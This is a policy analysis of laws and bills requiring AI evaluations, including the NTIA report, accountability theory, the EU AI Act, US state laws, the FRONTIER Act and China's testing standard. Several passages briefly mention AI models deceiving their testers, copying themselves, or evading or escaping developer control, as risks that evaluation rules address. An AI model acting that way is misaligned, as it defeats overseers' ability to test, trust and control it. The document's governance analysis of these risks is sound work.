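# Legal requirements for AI evaluations and their inputs: how they can hold developers accountable

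## What evaluation requirements are and how they could make developers answerable

An AI evaluation requirement legally obliges a company that develops AI models to test them, let outsiders test them, or provide the inputs for testing, such as documents and access to the model. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, said that legal requirements for evaluations and their inputs may be necessary "to make relevant actors answerable for their choices". It added that such governance could help AI development rather than impede it.

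The NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a very short chapter of a long report, makes both claims but does not support them equally. The first draws on an argument about accountability that runs through the whole report. The chapter supports the second only with a footnote quoting congressional testimony by the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury that brakes help people drive faster.

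### The NTIA report

Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024) makes eight recommendations to the federal government. The sixth is that federal agencies use existing or new powers to "require as needed" independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, in some cases both before release and on a continuing basis. According to the report, agencies may also have to require documentation and disclosure so that evaluators have the information they need.

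None of this was binding. The NTIA gives policy advice and has no power to regulate AI developers, so its recommendations create no duties until an agency or Congress acts on them. Some of the recommendations also built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The report is still useful for its reasoning and as a record of who wanted mandatory evaluation in 2023 and who did not.

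### Evaluations, audits and inputs

An evaluation is a structured test that produces findings others can check, such as measuring and recording the temperature of a restaurant's fridge. An audit is an evaluation of conduct or claims against a stated standard, such as when an inspector compares the kitchen with each point of the hygiene code and signs a report. Both require someone to provide inputs, such as access to the kitchen, the delivery notes, the cleaning log and a cook's time to answer questions.

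In AI, an evaluator examines either a model or how the developer handles the model's risks. The evaluation inputs are access to the model, data, code, documentation, records, staff and time. Access comes in degrees. An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its code and its internal computations.

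Testing a model and auditing its developer can lead to very different conclusions. An auditor may confirm that a developer followed its own published safety procedures but learn little about whether the model can help somebody build a weapon. According to the NTIA, independent evaluations should both verify what developers claim about their systems and measure the systems against outside benchmarks, but a law can require either one without the other.

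### What it takes to hold someone to account

The NTIA's word "answerable" needs a more precise definition before anyone can judge whether a law achieves it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, offered one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He complained that "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed using it only for a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

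Bovens was writing about the officials and agencies of the European Union, but his definition also fits companies. Goodman cites a definition of AI accountability by Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi that has the same actor and forum, and adds that developers must face consequences when their systems prove untrustworthy. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work, describes the accountability relationship as usually divided into the same three steps of explaining, questioning and facing consequences.

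Scholars have disagreed about the last step. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think the possibility of sanctions is essential, because it distinguishes accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". So a developer that passes every evaluation and is never fined is still accountable if it could have been fined. Bovens also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since a forum may reward good conduct, and since some of the worst penalties for a public figure are informal, such as having to explain themselves on television.

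Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no useful help to someone who wants to make a nerve agent, and puts the model on sale. Accountability for the decision to sell it can fail in four places.

- **No test.** The developer has only its own confidence to offer as a reason. A regulator who asks why the company thought the release safe gets an opinion, and the obligation to explain and justify is empty.
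- **No access.** The developer did run a test and reports a reassuring score. Nobody outside can find out whether the testers tried hard, or whether they tested the version that customers now use. The forum hears an explanation and has no means to question it.
- **No publication.** An outside evaluator repeats the test with full access, finds that the claim is wrong, and may tell only the developer. The finding exists but has reached no forum outside the company. A confidential report to a regulator would mend this for the regulator, while courts, customers and journalists would remain unable to judge.
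- **No sanction.** Everyone learns that the claim was wrong, and the developer goes on selling the model at no cost to itself.

The last two can partly make up for each other. Bad publicity is a consequence in Bovens's sense, so a duty to publish results puts some pressure on a developer even if the law provides no fine. The strength of that pressure depends on whether customers, investors or voters care, which a statute cannot determine.

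One body can examine a developer and another can punish it. Bovens gives the example of audit offices, which can expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy. They report their findings, and parliament puts pressure on the minister. Illinois's new AI law also separates these roles. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, a private auditor will examine the developer each year, the developer must send the report to a state agency and the attorney general, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. An evaluator can therefore be useful without the power to punish, as long as someone with that power receives the findings.

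Bovens defines accountability in terms of conduct, whereas most AI tests measure a model. A model's score on a weapons test becomes relevant to accountability when the developer has to justify a choice in light of it, such as releasing the model, delaying release, adding safeguards or ending testing. Testing before release is forward-looking, but it can still fit Bovens's view of accountability as something that happens after the fact, because the decision to release is itself conduct that a developer can explain the same day, and Bovens counts a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences.

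### Publishing is only part of it

Governments often start with disclosure because it is easy to require. Bovens argues that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because open information does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinize it. Goodman makes the same point about AI. A law might require developers to disclose details of their training data and the known limits of their models. That would help regulators, courts and buyers who act on the information, but "disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable". The report describes accountability as a chain in which documents, disclosures and access feed into evaluations, which then feed into liability, regulation and market pressure.

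The NTIA's *Developing Accountability Inputs* (2024) divides the information at the start of that chain into "push" and "pull". Developers push information out when they publish a report on a new model. Outsiders pull it when they get access to the system and investigate it themselves, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. Developers choose what to push, and even an honest one may leave out a test nobody thought to run or describe a result in the terms that suit it best. The power to pull lets a forum check those choices, which makes it the legal counterpart of Bovens's second step, the right to ask questions. A law that only requires developers to publish doesn't give outsiders this power, so questioning is left to those who can manage without it.

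Evaluations can also be internal, carried out by the developer, or independent, carried out by a person or body with no stake in the result. The NTIA wanted a mix of both. Developers know their models best and can test earliest, and their own assessments help them find risks and build skill. If they share those assessments, outsiders can check the work instead of repeating all of it. Independent evaluation can still be needed when a developer tests its own systems well, and the NTIA thought it may be necessary for the riskiest systems.

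### Mandatory or voluntary

The NTIA asked the public 34 questions in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 comments. Goodman reports that an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals, nearly half of whom were alarmed about AI companies' use of copyrighted work. The dispute over compulsory evaluation was largely among the roughly 175 organizations that commented, of which about 48% were from industry, 37% were advocacy groups and 15% were academic or research bodies. The comments therefore show the range of positions but are a poor guide to how many people hold each.

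Different kinds of organizations supported imposing requirements. According to the NTIA, the AI developer Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behavior. The testing would go through the federal standards institute NIST or through researchers with access. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, wanted mandatory audits. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers proposed a lighter requirement, under which a company would either disclose the outside assurance it had obtained or explain that no accountability work had taken place.

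OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments on testing before release, marking the origin of AI-generated content, and trust and safety. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also favored a voluntary approach, and the Roundtable asked the government to encourage companies to assess themselves. The law firm DLA Piper suggested mandatory mechanisms "where risks demand it" and voluntary incentives elsewhere, which is close to the position the NTIA eventually took.

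Whether an evaluation is compulsory and whether it is independent are separate choices, and a legislature can choose either without the other. The NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that BSA, a trade association of software companies, wanted the law to require impact assessments by developers and by the companies that deploy their systems, and that several commenters favored such internal assessments over independent audits.

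The disagreement is partly about whether buyers, insurers and reputation already push developers to submit to honest scrutiny. If they do, a legal duty would mostly add paperwork. Two commenters cited by the NTIA doubted that they do. One said that companies have few incentives to commission outside audits unless the law or their clients demand them. The other thought that the market, if it has any effect, probably favors lax auditors, because companies choose their own auditors. The disagreement is also about whether auditing is mature enough to require. TechNet, a technology industry group, called mandatory independent audits premature, and the employers' group HRPA said that mature, accepted standards for judging bias and fairness did not yet exist. Some opponents also pointed to the cost for smaller businesses.

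The NTIA conceded that standards were scarce, but argued that required evaluations, where warranted, provide a check on false claims and risky AI, and that requiring evaluations encourages better ones. This argument has some force, because few people will train as AI auditors if no one has to be audited, but the first developers under the rule would have to put up with immature audits. The lack of standards is also a stronger objection to some duties than to others. Audits need a standard to audit against, but a legislature could require developers to keep test records or give qualified testers access to a model while the standards are still in dispute, because those duties don't depend on an agreed pass mark.

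Some of the strongest doubts came from people who wanted more regulation. In a joint paper quoted by the NTIA, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC warned that complex frameworks relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and weaken regulators. They were most suspicious of audits that companies perform on themselves or buy from contractors. On this view, a weak evaluation requirement could be worse than none, because it gives a company a certificate it can use to deflect criticism.

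### The laws and bills

Several legislatures have since gone from debating whether to impose requirements to deciding what to require. The European Parliament had already adopted its text of the EU AI Act two weeks before the NTIA published its report. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. In the United States, states acted before the federal government. California and New York imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois followed in July 2026 and, as Levi and colleagues note, became the first state to require an annual independent audit. It did so even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers.

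Congress has considered several proposals but has not enacted any. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that its rules for frontier models built on the Illinois audit requirement and greatly expanded it. The draft would also have displaced, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models.

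The frontier part became a separate bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to a summary from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license private evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees. In November, a second bipartisan group released an outline for AI safety legislation, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

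| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | Law; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Law; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
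| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill before the House |

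## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A duty to evaluate applies only to the models a law covers. Legislators want to cover the few companies whose models could cause severe harm and exempt the thousands that build ordinary products on top of those models. Nobody can know how dangerous a model is before testing it, so the law has to base coverage on something easier to measure.

### What a drafter can measure

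The usual criterion for coverage is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But better methods produce the same capability with fewer operations, and outsiders can't easily check how many a developer used.

Revenue is simpler to check and spares small firms, but it describes the company rather than the model. A laboratory with rich investors and no products can train a very capable model without any revenue. A threshold based on development spending would cover that laboratory, but someone would have to decide which costs count. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. Its list does not include the cost of running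 finished models for customers.

A law can also cover systems based on what people use them for. The EU AI Act does this in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and those rules apply to both small and large models. This works less well for general-purpose models, because they have no single use and people who want help with a weapon won't say so. The FRONTIER Act would leave most rules about use to the states.

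The most direct measure would be what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) suggested in a June policy proposal that a capability threshold may make sense over time, because dangerous models may come to need less compute. But somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the duty to test it applies. To solve this, a legislature could require a short screening test for every model above a low compute threshold, and impose fuller duties on the developers of models that cause concern.

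The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the Department of Technology to prefer threshold definitions that let a company know early whether the law covers it, that are simple to apply, and that people outside the company can verify. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well but is hard for outsiders to verify.

### The thresholds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the company's size. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users.

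The laws in California, New York and Illinois set a compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, according to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

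The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and all of them require a model above 10^26 operations. The upper two add tests of revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion.

According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

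Because the conditions are joined by "and", a laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the bottom tier, even if it were training some of the most capable models in the world. The state laws have the same gap, since their upper tier depends on revenue alone. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this gap because a developer would need a model above 10^25 operations and either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a lower revenue figure of about $100 million.

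The FRONTIER Act also has a small gap in how it counts a corporate group's revenue. It defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns the developer directly, so a rich company could put its AI work in a subsidiary and keep its own revenue out of the total. This looks like a drafting error that a few words would fix.

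### One developer under every regime

Suppose a developer's largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The company earns $300 million a year, about $900 million over 36 months, and has spent $2 billion on AI development in that time. It sells the model in Europe and the United States.

The model is at eight times the EU threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, it triggers none of the frontier duties. The company easily meets the financial tests for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but those tests don't apply because the company has no model above 10^26 operations.

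Anthropic's proposal would probably leave this developer out too, for a different reason. The model is above 10^25 operations, but the developer's revenue is too low, and its spending of $2 billion over three years averages about $670 million a year. The developer would be covered only if it had spent more than $1 billion of that in one year.

Now suppose the developer gives the model another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model's status under both changes.

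| Regime | At 8 × 10^25 operations | At 1.1 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Release report and incident reports; no safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Lower tier only; no annual audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Lower tier only |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Nothing | Release report, incident reports, safety framework, annual compliance audit and registration; no assessment by a licensed verifier |

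The federal bill would require more of this company than any of the three states does, because the bill's large tier starts at a much lower revenue. The company would still be far from the top tier, where a developer would have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

### Capable models below the line

The example is plausible because many leading models are not well above 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

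The figure seems to include later stages of training, which the American definitions also count. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still be above the line.

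That exception keeps Anthropic within the laws if at least one of its models has crossed 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one such model, and the definition sets no time limit. But many of the duties apply only to frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, the release report is due when it deploys a frontier model, and an incident counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves one. If the company's next model is more capable but took 9 × 10^25 operations, none of those duties would cover it. The company might still publish the same information voluntarily, but nobody could require it to.

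The duties that apply to the company itself, which are registration, internal controls and the annual audit, continue whichever model it sells. But the auditor checks compliance with the framework, which need not mention the smaller model. The auditor could therefore accurately report that the company complies without examining its best product.

Spending tests would easily cover Anthropic, even though the compute test misses most of the models it released this year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers and wouldn't count under the FRONTIER Act, but the three-month total is about what the bill's top tier requires over three years.

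One response is to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, as the EU has done. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to that number when a bill drafted by Anthropic circulated in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His worry is fair for a threshold based on compute alone, because training runs of a given size get cheaper every year. It applies less to a threshold combined with a revenue or spending test, like the one in Anthropic's June proposal, although fixed dollar amounts also cover more companies as the industry grows.

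A drafter could also keep the 10^26 compute threshold, or a monetary one, for deciding which companies to cover, and then apply the duties to each covered company's most capable models regardless of their compute. This would close the gap for companies like Anthropic without covering any startups. It would not help with the developer in the worked example, which has no model above the compute threshold. To cover that developer, a legislature would need to lower the threshold or create a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

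### Who can move the thresholds

Any threshold set in 2025 or 2026 will become outdated, so it matters who can change it and in which direction. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. An early version of California's bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and its recommendations take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

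The FRONTIER Act would let the new under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years and set them at the level most likely to include the developers who present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

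Those instructions conflict with the under secretary's power, which doesn't include lowering the compute threshold. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, since more harmless companies will cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a dangerous model will need fewer operations. Nesov's rough arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and if training methods that arrived later in 2026 cut the operations needed by a factor of three, then an equally capable model now needs about 10^26. The bill covers only models above that number, so it could miss such a model. An under secretary who saw the problem could only leave the threshold unchanged and ask Congress to act.

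The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. For this bar, it defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. A company below 10^26 operations would therefore have no duties under the federal rules and be exempt from new state rules on the same subjects.

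### Modified models

Developers usually keep modifying a model after its first training run, and other companies often adapt models whose weights are public. The law has to specify when such a change creates new duties and who has them.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8 × 10^25 model, that is about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. The American definitions don't mention it, so a developer that uses a large model to generate training data for a small one may be able to count only the compute used to train the small one.

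California's definition covers a company only if the company itself used enough compute to meet the threshold, which protects a startup that makes small changes to a very large open model. The FRONTIER Act is less clear because it adds the compute from the original training run to that from later modifications without specifying who must have paid for each. A cautious startup might therefore be unsure whether a week of fine-tuning makes it a frontier developer.

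The bill also covers changes that require no training. A developer would have to publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how it deploys a frontier model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing the weights and adding a new feature. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the criteria.

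Emergency orders have the broadest coverage. They would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless an order provides otherwise, it covers versions of the model that have been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, regardless of how much compute the training used. Without that rule, a developer could avoid a suspension by copying most of the model's abilities into a smaller one.

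### Models used only inside the company

A law that applies only once a model is released would not cover the risks from models a developer uses internally. A developer may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Such a model can still help an employee do harm, escape the company's control or be stolen.

The FRONTIER Act's release report has the same trigger, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or testing doesn't count as deploying it. Other duties start before deployment. A large developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model internally, and the developer must send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. For the very large developers, the independent verifier's work also covers internal use. A frontier developer in the bottom tier would have to report a critical safety incident with an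 internal model, but would not have to report regularly on how it uses one.

California also requires large frontier developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The text of the law published by the law firm Sidley exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the state government is the only outside body certain to see them.

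EU law is weaker on unreleased models. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on the developer placing the model on the European market, and a recital of the AI Act excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A dispute over incidents involving AI agents in 2026 partly concerns how far the Act applies to unreleased models. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers should consider risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Code has little force unless the company has put the model on the market or plans to.

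## Specifying what must be evaluated and to what standard

A law that only requires developers to "evaluate the model" leaves nearly everything unspecified, including which dangers to test for and what results would be unacceptable. Legislators have filled this gap in four ways, by requiring developers to disclose whatever tests they ran, follow a safety framework they wrote themselves, test by the best available methods, or meet a safety standard set by someone else.

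Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. It asks the model 100 multiple-choice questions about virology, once each, with all the model's safety training in place. The model refuses or incorrectly answers most of them, and the developer concludes that the risk is low. This test is weak because a determined person would rephrase the questions, try many times and ask for practical help rather than answers to multiple-choice questions.

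### Disclosing whatever tests were run

The FRONTIER Act's release report requirement is a disclosure duty. Every frontier developer would have to report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much it relied on outsiders to make them. The developer in the example would comply by publishing the quiz and the score. It could be held accountable for describing the test dishonestly, but not for choosing a bad test. Experts could read the report and criticize the test, which might influence some customers.

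For the smallest developers, the duty may require even less. The bill's text, published by Rep. Trahan's office, covers assessments made "pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", but only large developers must have a framework. A bottom-tier developer without one could publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and omit risk. A drafter could prevent this by requiring developers to name each major risk and state publicly whether they tested for it, so that others could question them about any risk they hadn't tested for.

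### Following a self-written framework

California and Illinois require large frontier developers to follow a safety framework they write themselves, and the FRONTIER Act would too. Under the bill, the framework would have to cover the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it tests each model against them, and how the results affect its decision to release the model. An auditor would report each year whether the developer "substantially complied".

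Under this kind of duty, a developer is legally required only to do what it promised in its framework. A developer that promised to repeat the virology test with the safety training removed breaks the law if it skips that step, while one that promised only to ask 100 multiple-choice questions complies by asking them.

Companies may promise little, since a commitment as vague as "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. Publication discourages this because anyone can compare one company's framework with its rivals'. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer that significantly changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, and the under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for all frameworks. Those minimums could rule out relying on a quiz, but nobody will know how demanding they are until the under secretary writes them.

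### Testing by state-of-the-art methods

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers whose models pose systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing. This makes developers answerable for the quality of their methods. The virology quiz would probably not meet this standard, because better methods are in common use.

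The article doesn't name a single benchmark, method or score. As El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out, this leaves developers to work out what the duty means while experts still disagree about how to evaluate models. The voluntary Code of Practice gives much more detail. A company that signs it agrees to take roughly these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks the model could pose. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
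2. Gather information that doesn't depend on the particular model, such as research, incident data and forecasts.
3. Evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These may include question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, to find abilities nobody expected.
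4. Work out how the model could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be.
5. Compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that the company defined beforehand, allow a safety margin, and hold back if the risk is too high.

The Code also addresses the main weakness of the virology quiz by requiring testers to try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as likely misusers would. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them during the test. But the developer still defines how much risk is acceptable, so the EU approach gives regulators more say over how a developer tests than over what it may do with the results.

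The Code's legal force is also limited. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only an official European standard creates a legal presumption that they comply (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that didn't sign it. Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet Article 55, but they have little guidance on how to do so.

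### Meeting an outside standard

The FRONTIER Act would go furthest in what it requires of the largest developers. A licensed verifier would judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Rep. Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for the verifiers' work. A developer could no longer defend itself just by showing that it had followed its own framework, because the verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

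The bill defines catastrophic risk fairly precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill does not define the anticipated benefits that are weighed against this risk.

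An example with invented numbers shows what the test could permit. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will contribute to an attack that kills a million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes easily. At a chance of 1 in 200, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. No existing evaluation can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The bill neither requires nor excludes this arithmetic, and many people would reject a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths whatever the benefits.

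The test also compares total benefits with total risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if its developer had left out an inexpensive safeguard that would have halved the risk. Legislators could fix this by also asking whether any further safeguard would reduce the risk by more than it costs. This is often easier to answer because it requires estimating the effect of one safeguard rather than all the model's possible benefits.

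### China's numerical standard

China's rules include numerical criteria. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers generative AI services offered to the public and supports the process by which companies file these services with the authorities. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, and its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

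The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable answers in services such as medical information. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all of them. To test this, a company builds a main bank of at least 2,000 questions. This bank has at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning political content, other banned content and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The company also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It should update the main bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least monthly.

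The standard's forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from the same national committee, TC260. It has the same 90% pass mark and minimum question bank sizes, and it specifies how many questions to draw from each bank. For training data, both documents require a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and an automated check of at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean. The newer standard applies these checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

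Here is how an invented model would do under the 2024 sampling rules:

| Test | Questions drawn | Requirement | Model's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 912 clean (91.2%) | Pass |
| Outputs, checked by keyword | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 934 clean (93.4%) | Pass |
| Outputs, checked by a classification model | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 905 clean (90.5%) | Pass |
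| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 283 refused (94.3%) | Fail |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 14 refused (4.7%) | Pass |

The model needed 285 refusals and fell two short, so it fails. If the company meets every other requirement, the overall conclusion is that it "partially" meets the requirements. The company must explain the failure and, if it has already tried to meet the failed requirement, set out how it will do so. If the company ran the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report.

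A fixed pass mark of 285 is useful because a score of 283 clearly fails and a company can't choose its own mark. The paired refusal tests are also well designed, because a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

But the result depends partly on chance. A model that would refuse 95% of all such questions, and so meets the standard, would fail a test of 300 randomly drawn questions about 43% of the time. A model that would refuse only 93% would pass about 10% of the time, and a company allowed to keep drawing new samples could eventually pass by luck. Larger samples would reduce the problem, as would a rule that counts every attempt.

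A single pass mark for all 31 risks also hides where the failures are. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism, about 25 will appear in a draw of 1,000. The model could answer all of them badly and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The company also controls how hard the test is, because it writes the questions, so a fixed pass mark is a weaker standard than it appears.

The numbers also cover what a model says much more than what it could help someone do. TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but gave no test or pass mark for any of these. Counting offensive answers is much easier than measuring whether a model would help a competent biologist make a weapon.

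### How common binding duties are

Outside China and the United States, governments have written many rules about evaluation but made few of them binding. Schwab and colleagues examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which had a frontier developer by their definition. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, using AI to help extract the text. They recorded each relevant provision separately and noted where a thorough search had found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

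Of the 20 jurisdictions reviewed, 16 had provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, 136 in total. Only six of these provisions were in binding law, and four of those six required an evaluation of some kind. The other 130 were in guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had bills that would make evaluation mandatory.

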